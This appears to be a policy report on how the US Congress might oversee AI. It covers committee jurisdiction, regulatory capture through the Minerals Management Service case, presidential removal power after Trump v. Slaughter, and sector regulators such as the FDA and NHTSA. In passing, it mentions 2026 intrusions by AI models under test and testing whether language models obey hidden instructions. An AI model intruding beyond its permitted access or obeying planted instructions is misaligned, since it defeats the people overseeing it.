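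Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI in September 2026 (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After Democrats won both chambers in November, the idea entered the race for Senate majority leader between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. On November 19, Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to both men proposing a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with AI. He said it could "complement" the existing committees but did not say whether it could send bills to the floor. He also hoped it would help make Democrats the party Americans trust on AI, which might make Republicans less willing to cooperate.

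On November 23, Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Van Hollen had replied with a broader plan. He wanted a bipartisan joint committee to help develop legislation, stronger oversight by the existing committees, and a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until 1995. A spokesperson for Schumer said the senator had been working for months with incoming Democratic committee chairs on an AI agenda for January. Schumer's approach would keep the existing committees in charge.

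Sitting chairs and senior members opposed a homeland security committee for reasons that would also apply to AI. In 2005 John Dingell, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, objected to creating "a special committee every time we face a crisis". James Oberstar, his counterpart on Transportation, predicted that a new committee would need years to match the work of existing ones. Such a delay is a serious objection for AI because developers release new models every few months, although a new committee could borrow experienced staff.

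Other proposals would also bring the two chambers together. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who supports Van Hollen, wants a bipartisan committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* calls for a joint committee to address the automation of AI research. Baird would put leaders of the relevant committees on a temporary commission, which could bring them into the discussion without taking away their jurisdiction.

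By early December neither chamber had created an AI committee. Three House members were starting an AI safety caucus, but a caucus can't issue subpoenas or approve bills. Existing committees were already preparing to use their powers. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have promised. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, has promised one into Nvidia and the Commerce Department. An AI office inside Commerce could therefore open while the department is under investigation.

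### What a bill can settle

| Issue | What the statute can do | What each chamber has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Place the office in a department and define its work, which influences where later bills go | Which committee leads on AI bills, and how long others may hold them |
| Reports and testimony | Require one yearly report and a yearly appearance before named committees | Whether other committees also call the office's head to testify |
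| Money | Authorize a sum for a fixed period, or fund the office outside yearly appropriations | Which appropriations subcommittee handles its budget |
| Leadership | Require Senate confirmation | Which Senate committee questions the nominee |
| A new AI committee | Create a joint committee, if both chambers agree | Whether to create a select committee, and whether it can issue subpoenas or approve bills |

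Small drafting choices can change which committees get involved. A tax on AI developers would bring in the Ways and Means and Finance committees. Because the FRONTIER Act does not require Senate confirmation of the under secretary, no Senate committee could question an appointee at a confirmation hearing before they take office. An authorization that expires after a few years would force the lead committees to review the office's powers, but the office could lose those powers if Congress failed to agree on renewing them.

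Naming a committee in a statute doesn't protect its jurisdiction, because either chamber can change its own rules. Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy by law, but in January 1977 the House used a rules change to take away the committee's power over legislation, months before Congress formally abolished it.

The House adopts its rules at the start of each Congress, so its next easy opportunity to name a lead AI committee is January 3, 2027. The Senate's rules carry over from one Congress to the next, but senators can change committee jurisdictions by resolution at any time. If the two chambers choose committees with matching responsibilities before they pass an AI bill, the new office's leaders will know from its first day which committees they answer to.

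## Protecting the agency from industry capture and political pressure

The companies an AI agency regulates will try to influence its decisions, and so will the White House, whichever committees oversee the agency. Protecting it from one can expose it to the other. Leaders the president cannot replace may side with industry for years, but a president who can replace them can also overrule the agency's experts.

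### How to tell capture from honest agreement

A decision that pleases a company does not prove capture, even if the officials involved had a motive to please it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, list what a person alleging capture should show:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough that evidence could prove the claim wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted.
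3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Some famous evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that regulated railroads. Olney predicted that the Interstate Commerce Commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

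The test is strict, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases. Companies rarely leave a record of private pressure. If an agency's leaders repeatedly overrule their technical staff, that is therefore a reason to investigate, but proving capture would require evidence of what the companies did.

The June 2026 order on AI security shows how hard it is to prove industry capture. If officials dropped mandatory testing from the draft to meet industry concerns, then the industry helped shift the policy in its favor. To prove capture, a critic would still have to show that mandatory testing would have served the public.

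Capture can also be weak or strong. In weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. Moss and Carpenter, in the same book's conclusion, suspect that strong capture is far less common. An AI office that sometimes gives developers too much time to fix a fault may need better rules, but that would not justify closing it.

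Early theories of capture mostly concerned rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Large AI developers could seek such protection by supporting a licensing requirement that small companies cannot afford to meet. They could also try to weaken or prevent regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

| Route | How it can change a decision | What to look for in an AI agency |
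|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Officials go easy on a company that might hire them | Officials who later join developers made more lenient decisions than colleagues who stayed |
| Information | Officials depend on the company's account of its own product | The agency drops a concern after seeing only the developer's tests |
| Money | Companies donate to politicians who control the agency's budget or leadership | A politician presses for a donor's release date |
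| Threats | Companies threaten lawsuits or political retaliation | Staff drop a case although the evidence has not changed |
| Shared outlook | Officials who deal with the industry every day adopt its assumptions | Staff accept an argument from a developer that they would reject from a critic |

Capture through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to prove. Officials may think like engineers at AI companies because they trained at the same universities. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a shared outlook counts as capture only if companies deliberately encouraged it for their own benefit and the public was worse off as a result.

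### The Minerals Management Service

The best-known recent allegation of capture concerns the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Interior Secretary James Watt created MMS in 1982 because the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in unpaid royalties, which companies owe for oil and gas taken from public property. MMS collected royalties, leased offshore areas to oil companies and regulated the safety of their drilling. It was taking in more than $8 billion a year by 2008, when the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. oil agency scandal unfolds* reported on the inspector general's findings.

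#### The inspector general's findings

The scandal was in the royalty-in-kind program, whose roughly 50 employees accepted royalties in oil and gas instead of cash and then sold the fuel. An employee's complaint led the Interior Department's inspector general, Earl Devaney, to investigate in 2006. According to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, Devaney's reports accused 19 workers of misconduct. Nine had accepted industry gifts such as trips and event tickets, and two of those nine had sexual relationships with industry contacts.

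Devaney (2008) told Congress in *Testimony of Earl E. Devaney* that the worst problem was a "culture of exclusivity" among employees who thought the ordinary rules did not apply to them. He said most of the program's staff had taken no part in the misconduct. He recommended banning all gifts, adopting a strict code of conduct and changing whom the program reported to, because its distant managers had missed the misconduct. The Minerals Management Service's *MMS Director Announces Personnel Actions Against Employees Involved in RIK Investigation* (2008) lists penalties ranging from a warning letter to dismissal.

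The royalty staff worked in a different division from the drilling inspectors, so their misconduct was not evidence that the inspectors were lenient. But in May 2010 the inspector general reported similar problems among inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Some had accepted gifts from oil companies, and one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

#### Deepwater Horizon

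On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in US history. In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama had appointed to investigate, traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. Its report lists nine examples of company decisions that increased the risk. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had approved one of them, the placement of a cement plug unusually deep in the well.

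The commission also blamed the government. Under several administrations, MMS tried to require companies to adopt comprehensive safety management plans, but industry objections delayed the requirement until after the spill. MMS also proposed making companies report more data on accidents and near misses, but dropped the proposal after the White House budget office agreed with the industry that it would cost too much. MMS's budget stayed flat or shrank over two decades in which deepwater production boomed.

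This is better evidence of capture than the gifts, because it shows companies acting to stop particular safety rules. But the industry did not cause the shift alone, because the bureau was partly doing what Congress, two presidents and much of the public wanted. Carrigan found that MMS employees testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt with regulation from 1982 to 1995, but at only one from 1996 to 2009. In a Gallup poll a month before the spill, Americans favored putting energy production ahead of the environment by seven percentage points. The record supports a finding of weak, corrosive capture, but it does not show how much stricter the rules would have been without the industry's pressure.

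#### Did separation change behavior?

In May 2010 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. The revenue office opened that October, and the leasing and safety bureaus separated a year later.

The National Commission thought this did not go far enough. It wanted Congress to create a safety agency in the Interior Department, with its own legal authority, a director serving a term of five or six years, funding from industry fees and higher pay for engineers. Congress never passed such a law.

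The division changed daily work little. Carrigan describes the revenue staff as already largely separate before 2010. The leasing and safety bureaus kept the same New Orleans office and computer system, and officials identified 49 ways they depended on each other. The Interior Department issued the most important new rule in October 2010, before the two bureaus separated, finally requiring the safety management plans that industry had resisted. That timing suggests that the spill mattered more than the reorganization.

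The safety bureau was slow to improve. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that it still relied on investigation procedures from before the spill. In 2017 a GAO official told Congress that headquarters mistrusted the regional staff and relied on consultants instead, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*. The Energy Workforce & Technology Council, an industry group, reported that the bureau then carried out more than 180 reforms and that GAO removed the restructuring of offshore oversight from its High-Risk List in 2021. In a separate review, GAO found that the bureau did not effectively enforce the deadlines for companies to remove old wells and platforms.

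Separation did give safety a regular place on the department's agenda. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, said the safety bureau's head attended regular meetings with the department's political leaders (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). Before 2010, those leaders had mostly discussed offshore safety only after an accident. Cruickshank thinks a combined agency could give safety the same attention if its leaders wanted to.

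That may soon be tested, because in July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus again with an order titled *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. Revenue collection stays separate. According to the order, the two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, and reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations, not the organization of MMS. This account is selective, because the National Commission blamed the companies for the immediate causes but also concluded that MMS's mixed duties had weakened it. Democrats have asked GAO to investigate the merger, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office.

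It will be hard to tell what effect the merger itself has, because the bureaus have also shrunk from about 1,500 full-time employees to about 1,000. But Salazar separated the bureaus by order, so a later secretary could reunite them the same way. If Congress wants separate offices for testing AI models and promoting them, it should require that by statute.

### Is industry capturing AI policy?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is easier in AI because the technology changes rapidly, companies know much more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. These are reasons to expect capture, but they don't show that it has happened.

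*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of industry influence by Kevin Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues the government takes up, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The experts worried mostly about missing or weak regulation, or rules that favor some goals too heavily over others. The study helps identify where to look for industry influence, but it reports what experts believed and does not trace a particular decision to a company's action.

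A newer study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026), tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material. It examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were overwhelming officials. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. However, a small group of organizations accounted for over half of the cases in which commenters cited their own work.

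Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. They counted the evidence that commenters supplied but did not measure whether officials used it, and they cannot rule out influence through private meetings. A company that can call a senior official may have little reason to cite much evidence in a public comment.

Evidence on other routes to industry capture mostly shows that companies have opportunities to influence officials. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million in commitments. Staff also move between government and industry. For example, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. None of these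 facts shows that an official changed a decision to please a company.

The agency's reliance on companies for access to models may be a more serious weakness. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test major new models before release. These agreements are voluntary, so testers who publish an embarrassing result risk losing access to the next model. That gives them a reason to soften their findings even if nobody makes a threat. A legal right to test models would remove most of this pressure.

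Some critics argue against a central AI regulator because it could be captured. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that groups other than AI developers could also capture it. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may lose business to AI and could press a regulator to restrict it. The warning is fair, but it also applies to existing regulators. The medical profession, for example, already has close ties to the agencies that oversee medicine.

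### What the Supreme Court changed in June 2026

Congress could once protect members of independent commissions from political pressure by letting the president remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935.

In March 2025 President Trump removed two FTC commissioners, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

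The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the reasoning that the president must be able to remove anyone who uses executive power, because the Constitution gives that power to the president alone. An agency uses executive power when it writes rules that bind private parties, decides cases against them or sues them for the government, and the FTC does all three.

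The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) interprets it as allowing the president to remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. The Congressional Research Service considers similar protections against removal legally weak at dozens of agencies, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The commission can still reject the energy secretary's proposals, as it did in 2018, but the president can probably now fire the commissioners who do so.

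#### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day. In August 2025 Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged false statements in mortgage documents. The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. The president had to tell her what the evidence was and give her a deadline and a way to respond.

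The majority also held that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors. According to Paul, Weiss, the Court relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that operated free of presidential control and established a tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics. In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get this exception.

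An AI commission could not easily claim the same exception, because there was no similar institution in the country's first decades. Its supporters could still argue that safety tests need as much protection from politics as interest rates do.

#### What Congress can no longer promise

Congress can no longer protect members of an AI commission from being fired for disagreeing with the president if the commission can write binding rules, punish companies or sue them. A body that only tested models and published the results would have a better argument for protection, because it would not be using power against anyone. The Supreme Court did not define the limits of executive power, so that argument might not succeed.

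The FRONTIER Act's under secretary would be in an even weaker position, because the commerce secretary could normally fire them. The Court left open whether the president can directly fire officials whom a department head appoints, but the president could get the same result by replacing the secretary.

Congress should also state in any AI bill that the agency's other powers survive if a court strikes down its leaders' protection from being fired. In *Slaughter*, the Court did not decide whether the FTC's powers depended on that protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch called for returning agencies' legislative and judicial powers to Congress and the courts in a separate opinion quoted in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026). If more justices agreed, a law that let an AI agency write broad rules could be at risk.

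### Should the president control the experts?

The case for presidential control is that voters can hold the president responsible at elections, while they cannot vote out an AI commissioner. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commentary in the conservative Daily Signal, stresses that the ruling gives this control to a president of any party.

Presidential control could also correct industry capture. Suppose developers win over three of an AI commission's five members, and those three have four years left in their terms. If the president can remove them only for cause, a new president elected on a promise of stricter oversight might have to wait until the next election to replace them. If the president can fire them at will, the new president could replace them as soon as the Senate confirmed their successors.

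Voters can judge a president's decision only if they know what the experts found, and a White House that controls the agency can keep a test result from the public. In 2025 the top offshore safety regulator in Alaska wrote in a public comment that staff cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels". Northey and Stevenson report that the administration put him on leave after the comment made news. His bureau was never independent, but *Slaughter* lets a president treat commissioners in much the same way.

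Presidential control can also make capture easier. The near-miss reporting proposal failed after the White House budget office accepted the oil industry's objections. An AI company could likewise get its way by persuading the White House instead of the agency.

A law could leave decisions to the president but protect the evidence behind them. The agency's testers would sign their findings and send them to Congress and the agency's leaders at the same time, with any dangerous details in a classified annex. The president could still approve the release of a model that the testers considered unsafe, but could not change their findings. A president might challenge this arrangement too, but it has a better chance of surviving in court than a ban on firing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

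### The remaining safeguards

No other safeguard replaces protection from removal. The ratings in the table are judgments about how well each would work for an AI agency.

| Safeguard | Against industry pressure | Against political pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Weak, because officials may want an industry job afterward | Weak, because the president can probably end the term early |
| Fees from developers | Weak if the agency's income depends on approvals | Moderate, because Congress can still lower the fees |
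| Public reporting | Strong if outsiders can check the data | Strong until officials stop the reports |
| Inspectors general | Strong against gifts and secret deals, weaker against lenient rules | Weak, because the president can remove them |
| Hiring and exit rules | Moderate | Weak |
| Private auditors | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | Moderate, because they work outside the government |
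| State enforcement | Moderate, because companies also lobby states | Strong unless federal law overrides it |
| Court review | Mixed, because companies can sue more easily than the public | Strong against unlawful orders, weak against inaction |

#### Terms and voting rules

A fixed term still has some value because the president must openly fire an official who has three years left, instead of quietly letting an appointment expire. But it does not guarantee that the official will stay. The FBI director has a ten-year term, and Trump fired James Comey in 2017 after less than four years.

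Congress could also require more than a simple majority for important decisions. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require support from at least one other member. But if the president fired the other two members and left their seats empty, the remaining three could not make any important decisions, which would benefit companies that wanted no new rules. A better design would apply the four-vote rule only to decisions that weaken a safety requirement, so an incomplete commission could still respond to an emergency.

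#### Money

The National Commission wanted offshore oil companies to pay for their regulator through fees, as telecommunications companies do. At the time, inspection fees covered only about 3 percent of the offshore regulator's budget. Fees can protect an agency from yearly budget fights, but Congress can still cut funding that comes from outside the yearly budget, as the consumer bureau's cutbacks show.

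The fees that developers pay the agency should not depend on approvals, because the agency would then lose money each time it refused one. Large developers could instead pay a yearly fee based on their size.

#### Reports and inspectors general

Public reports let outside experts challenge a bad decision only if someone reads them. Carrigan found that the number of articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in two major newspapers rose from 20 in March 2010 to more than 200 in May, then fell most of the way back by August. An AI agency's reports should therefore go to people whose job is to follow up on them, such as congressional staff and GAO's auditors.

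Inspectors general can demand internal records and protect employees who report misconduct. They are better at finding violations of rules than at spotting rules that are too weak. The seven reports that Devaney described to Congress in 2008 covered leases, royalties and employee conduct, not whether drilling was safe. An AI agency's inspector general should also have to check a sample of the agency's technical decisions, with help from outside experts.

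Inspectors general have little job security themselves. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Interior Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

#### Hiring and exit rules

Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they handled. Senior officials generally cannot lobby their old agency for a year after they leave. Former officials can still advise a company behind the scenes. Rules also need enforcement. Carrigan reports that three senior MMS revenue employees ignored restrictions on former staff and helped two retired colleagues get consulting work with the bureau.

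Strict conflict-of-interest rules could drive away the people an AI agency most needs. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a two-year ban on joining any of them could keep a former tester out of the field. Congress could limit the ban to developers whose models the tester had tested, and pay part of the tester's salary while it lasted. New employees should have to sell any shares in AI companies and stay out of decisions about their former employers for a set period.

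#### Private auditors

Private auditors can add staff that the government cannot hire quickly, but they may fear losing a client. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire its own auditor. It would be safer for the agency to assign licensed auditors at random and pay them from a common fund. Some conflicts of interest would remain, because a few audit firms would still depend on a few developers for most of their work.

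#### Courts and states

Courts can stop an agency from ignoring the law, whether it does so for industry or the president. But companies can also sue to delay safety rules. In October 2010 a federal court struck down a notice that had tightened offshore safety requirements after the spill, because MMS had issued it without taking public comment. By then the department had put many of the same requirements into an emergency rule.

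People who want stricter regulation usually have a harder time in court. They must show that the agency's failure harmed them, and judges are reluctant to tell an agency which companies to investigate. Congress could make these lawsuits easier by setting firm duties, such as testing every model above a given threshold, and letting outside groups sue when the agency does not perform them.

State attorneys general can act even when a federal agency will not, and the president cannot fire them. California's attorney general, for example, can seek fines from large AI developers that break the state's 2025 law on safety plans and incident reports. The main weakness of this safeguard is that federal law can override state law. Carpenter and Moss describe how two federal banking regulators used this power in the 1990s and early 2000s to block states from applying their mortgage laws to national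 banks and federal savings institutions. If Congress overrides state AI laws, it could still let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules that replace them.

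## Overseeing AI through existing regulators

Congress could avoid the cost and delay of starting an agency by leaving AI to the regulators it already has. Under distributed oversight, a regulator uses its existing statute and needs no law about AI. It decides whether the statute covers a product that contains AI, for example as a medical device or a car. If so, the maker has the same duties as the maker of any other product of that kind.

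### A diabetes app at the Food and Drug Administration

UpDoc, a California company, makes a phone app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A doctor sets the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for changing the dose. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing or talking, and the software calculates the next dose within the doctor's limits. If a patient reports a symptom the doctor's plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

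The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists several exceptions, including wellness apps and some software that advises doctors who can check its reasoning themselves. An app that tells patients how much insulin to take clearly falls under FDA regulation.

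UpDoc therefore needed clearance before it could sell the app. It used the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, in this case an older insulin calculator called d-Nav. According to the FDA's clearance letter and summary (2025), the agency received the application on September 29, 2025 and cleared the app 85 days later. The company submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests, and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, but it did no clinical testing for the application.

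After clearance, the company must still report injuries and follow quality rules. The FDA approved some changes in advance, such as adding new insulin products or a Spanish version. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* allows these changes only if the software passes all its tests and the core dosing logic stays the same. Federal law requires the company to get a new clearance before making any major change beyond these.

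Neither FDA document mentions a language model. But according to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. Another law firm, Steptoe, identifies this as the December clearance and explains that the language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. The consultancy Innolitics noted in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the announcement might instead refer to a newer clearance that was not yet public.

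As late as September, The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reported that no authorized device used generative AI. Sources can disagree on this because the public record does not identify the models inside a device. In a 2025 version of its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the FDA encouraged companies to include that information in their public summaries. Until they do, nobody outside the FDA can tell how many devices depend on the same general-purpose model. Doctors would want to know this if that model proved faulty.

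The FDA handles many AI products. Its list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025. In July 2025, 96% of the devices then listed had come through the 510(k) route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The clinical evidence is often thin. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* cites a review of 691 devices in which 1.6% had data from a randomized trial and companies later recalled 5.8%. A recall does not mean a patient was hurt, and many of these devices only help a radiologist read a scan.

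### Tesla's Autopilot at the highway safety regulator

Car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve the vehicles before they go on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no driving test for software. NHTSA can act when a vehicle defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, so its evidence usually comes from crashes.

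In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles or equipment at emergency scenes. The agency required Tesla to hand over data, with fines for refusing, and asked 12 other carmakers about their systems for comparison. The investigators concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers paying attention.

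Tesla disagreed but recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began, and sent them a software update with more warnings. Crashes continued, so in April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked.

NHTSA also learns of problems through a 2021 order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving important details out of its reports on a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

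The FDA can keep a dangerous app off the market but has to judge it before many people have used it, while NHTSA has evidence from real roads but only after people have been exposed to the risk. Both rely on basic powers that Congress granted decades before modern AI, in 1966 for cars and 1976 for medical devices.

### The case for relying on sector regulators

In March 2026 the Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" but instead support AI in each sector through "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards. The framework followed a December 2025 executive order on the same subject, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*.

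Expertise is the framework's only reason for relying on existing regulators, but it is a good one. Judging UpDoc's app requires knowing what happens to a patient who takes too much insulin, which a specialist in language models may not know. Supporters can add that existing regulators already have legal powers, while a new agency might not have its first rules for more than a year. The risks also vary among products that contain neural networks, since a wrong insulin dose has little in common with a car that fails to brake.

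A more developed argument for using existing regulators is that they already have relationships with the companies they supervise, which a new AI agency would have to build from nothing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., August 2026) examined five documents on AI in finance. None was a statute, but the paper classified 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection, and in the United Arab Emirates it could lose its license.

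One can favor relying on existing regulators and still think they need more power. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, proposed in 2023 that Congress keep the sector regulators but let them demand data about important algorithms and write rules for those algorithms. His proposal is stronger than the White House's position because it addresses the complaint that old statutes do not give regulators the access they need.

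Another weakness of the framework is that it would bar states from regulating AI development, though they could still enforce their general laws on fraud or child protection. The White House wanted national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, but it did not ask Congress to give them rulemaking powers. A frontier developer could therefore face no binding safety rules, federal or state, until its model became part of a product that some regulator covered.

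### Three weaknesses

#### General-purpose models belong to no sector

A person can ask a general chatbot the same insulin question that UpDoc's app answers. Whether the chatbot is a medical device depends largely on its maker's stated purpose for it. McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, wrote that generative AI had "largely escaped" the FDA, and that OpenAI's new ChatGPT Health might bring the company under the agency's regulation when professionals used the product.

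Even when the FDA regulates a product, it deals mainly with the device maker, not the company that trained the underlying model. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which suggested testing such devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with benchmarks followed by checks in the clinic. The law firm Katten points out that monitoring after release might have to cover the underlying model as well as the device. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, the agency also asked what should happen when a supplier changes its model at a time the device maker does not control.

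These were still only questions when the comment period closed in October. GAO had already recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify the changes to its legal authority that it needs to oversee AI devices and report them to Congress. Congress later required the FDA to report on its powers to monitor these devices after release.

The same gap appears abroad. Schwab and colleagues found 97 provisions on AI in sector-specific documents. Only four involved evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of them was enforceable. A regulator that uses an existing reporting system for AI also keeps that system's triggers, so even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported to anyone if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment. The 2026 intrusions by models under test are similar, since they involved no patient, car or deceived customer.

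#### Expertise is spread thinly

Every regulator that handles AI needs people who understand it. Suppose the government has 40 such specialists and divides them equally among ten regulators. If a thorough investigation takes eight specialists, no regulator could conduct one alone, although the 40 together could conduct five at once.

Recent staffing at these regulators is a concern. NHTSA lost more than a quarter of its employees in 2025. Its automated driving team had about seven people and reportedly lost three in that February's layoffs. The Transportation Department's inspector general had already found in 2023 that NHTSA's defect investigators were missing their own deadlines. The FDA dismissed some of its AI device reviewers in February 2025 and within weeks asked several to return.

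Some of the duplication is necessary, because an expert on automated braking cannot simply switch to reviewing an insulin app. The waste is in work that all regulators share, such as testing whether a language model invents facts or obeys hidden instructions. The 2025 cuts could also have hit a central AI body, so they are evidence that small teams are fragile, not that spreading oversight across regulators caused the losses.

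#### Rules conflict or do not match

The FDA's letter to UpDoc warns that clearance does not mean the product complies with laws that other agencies enforce. McGuireWoods lists health privacy law and rules on practicing medicine among the other laws to consider. Most of these duties are cumulative and do not conflict. The more serious dispute may be over which regulator has authority. States, not the FDA, license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

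State and federal requirements do sometimes contradict each other directly. In June 2023 NHTSA told carmakers not to comply with a Massachusetts law on sharing vehicle data with repair shops, because hackers might use the required connection to control a car. Two months later it accepted a short-range connection as a way to satisfy both the state law and federal safety law.

Regulators' unequal powers are probably a more common problem. GAO reported in May 2025 that the federal regulator of credit unions, unlike the bank regulators, cannot examine the technology companies that supply the institutions it oversees. If a bank and a credit union buy the same AI lending tool, only the bank's regulator can examine the company that sells it.

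### Two attempts to coordinate from the center

#### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 tested whether the White House could coordinate the agencies without merging them. It gave more than 50 agencies and offices roughly 150 tasks, most with deadlines, and set up a White House council to track the work. The tasks included writing guidance, hiring specialists and assessing AI's risks to critical infrastructure.

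After a year, the White House reported that the agencies had completed more than 100 tasks, all on schedule. GAO independently checked 13 requirements on management and hiring and found that the responsible agencies had met them all. The government also hired more than 250 AI specialists.

The agencies responsible for sectors such as energy and transportation sent their required risk assessments to the Department of Homeland Security on time. But GAO found in December 2024 that none of them had properly measured how likely each harm was and how bad it would be. GAO blamed gaps in the guidance that the department had given every agency.

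The order also could not create new regulatory powers, and it only "encouraged" independent commissions to use the ones they had. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers of the largest models to report regularly on their training and safety tests. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

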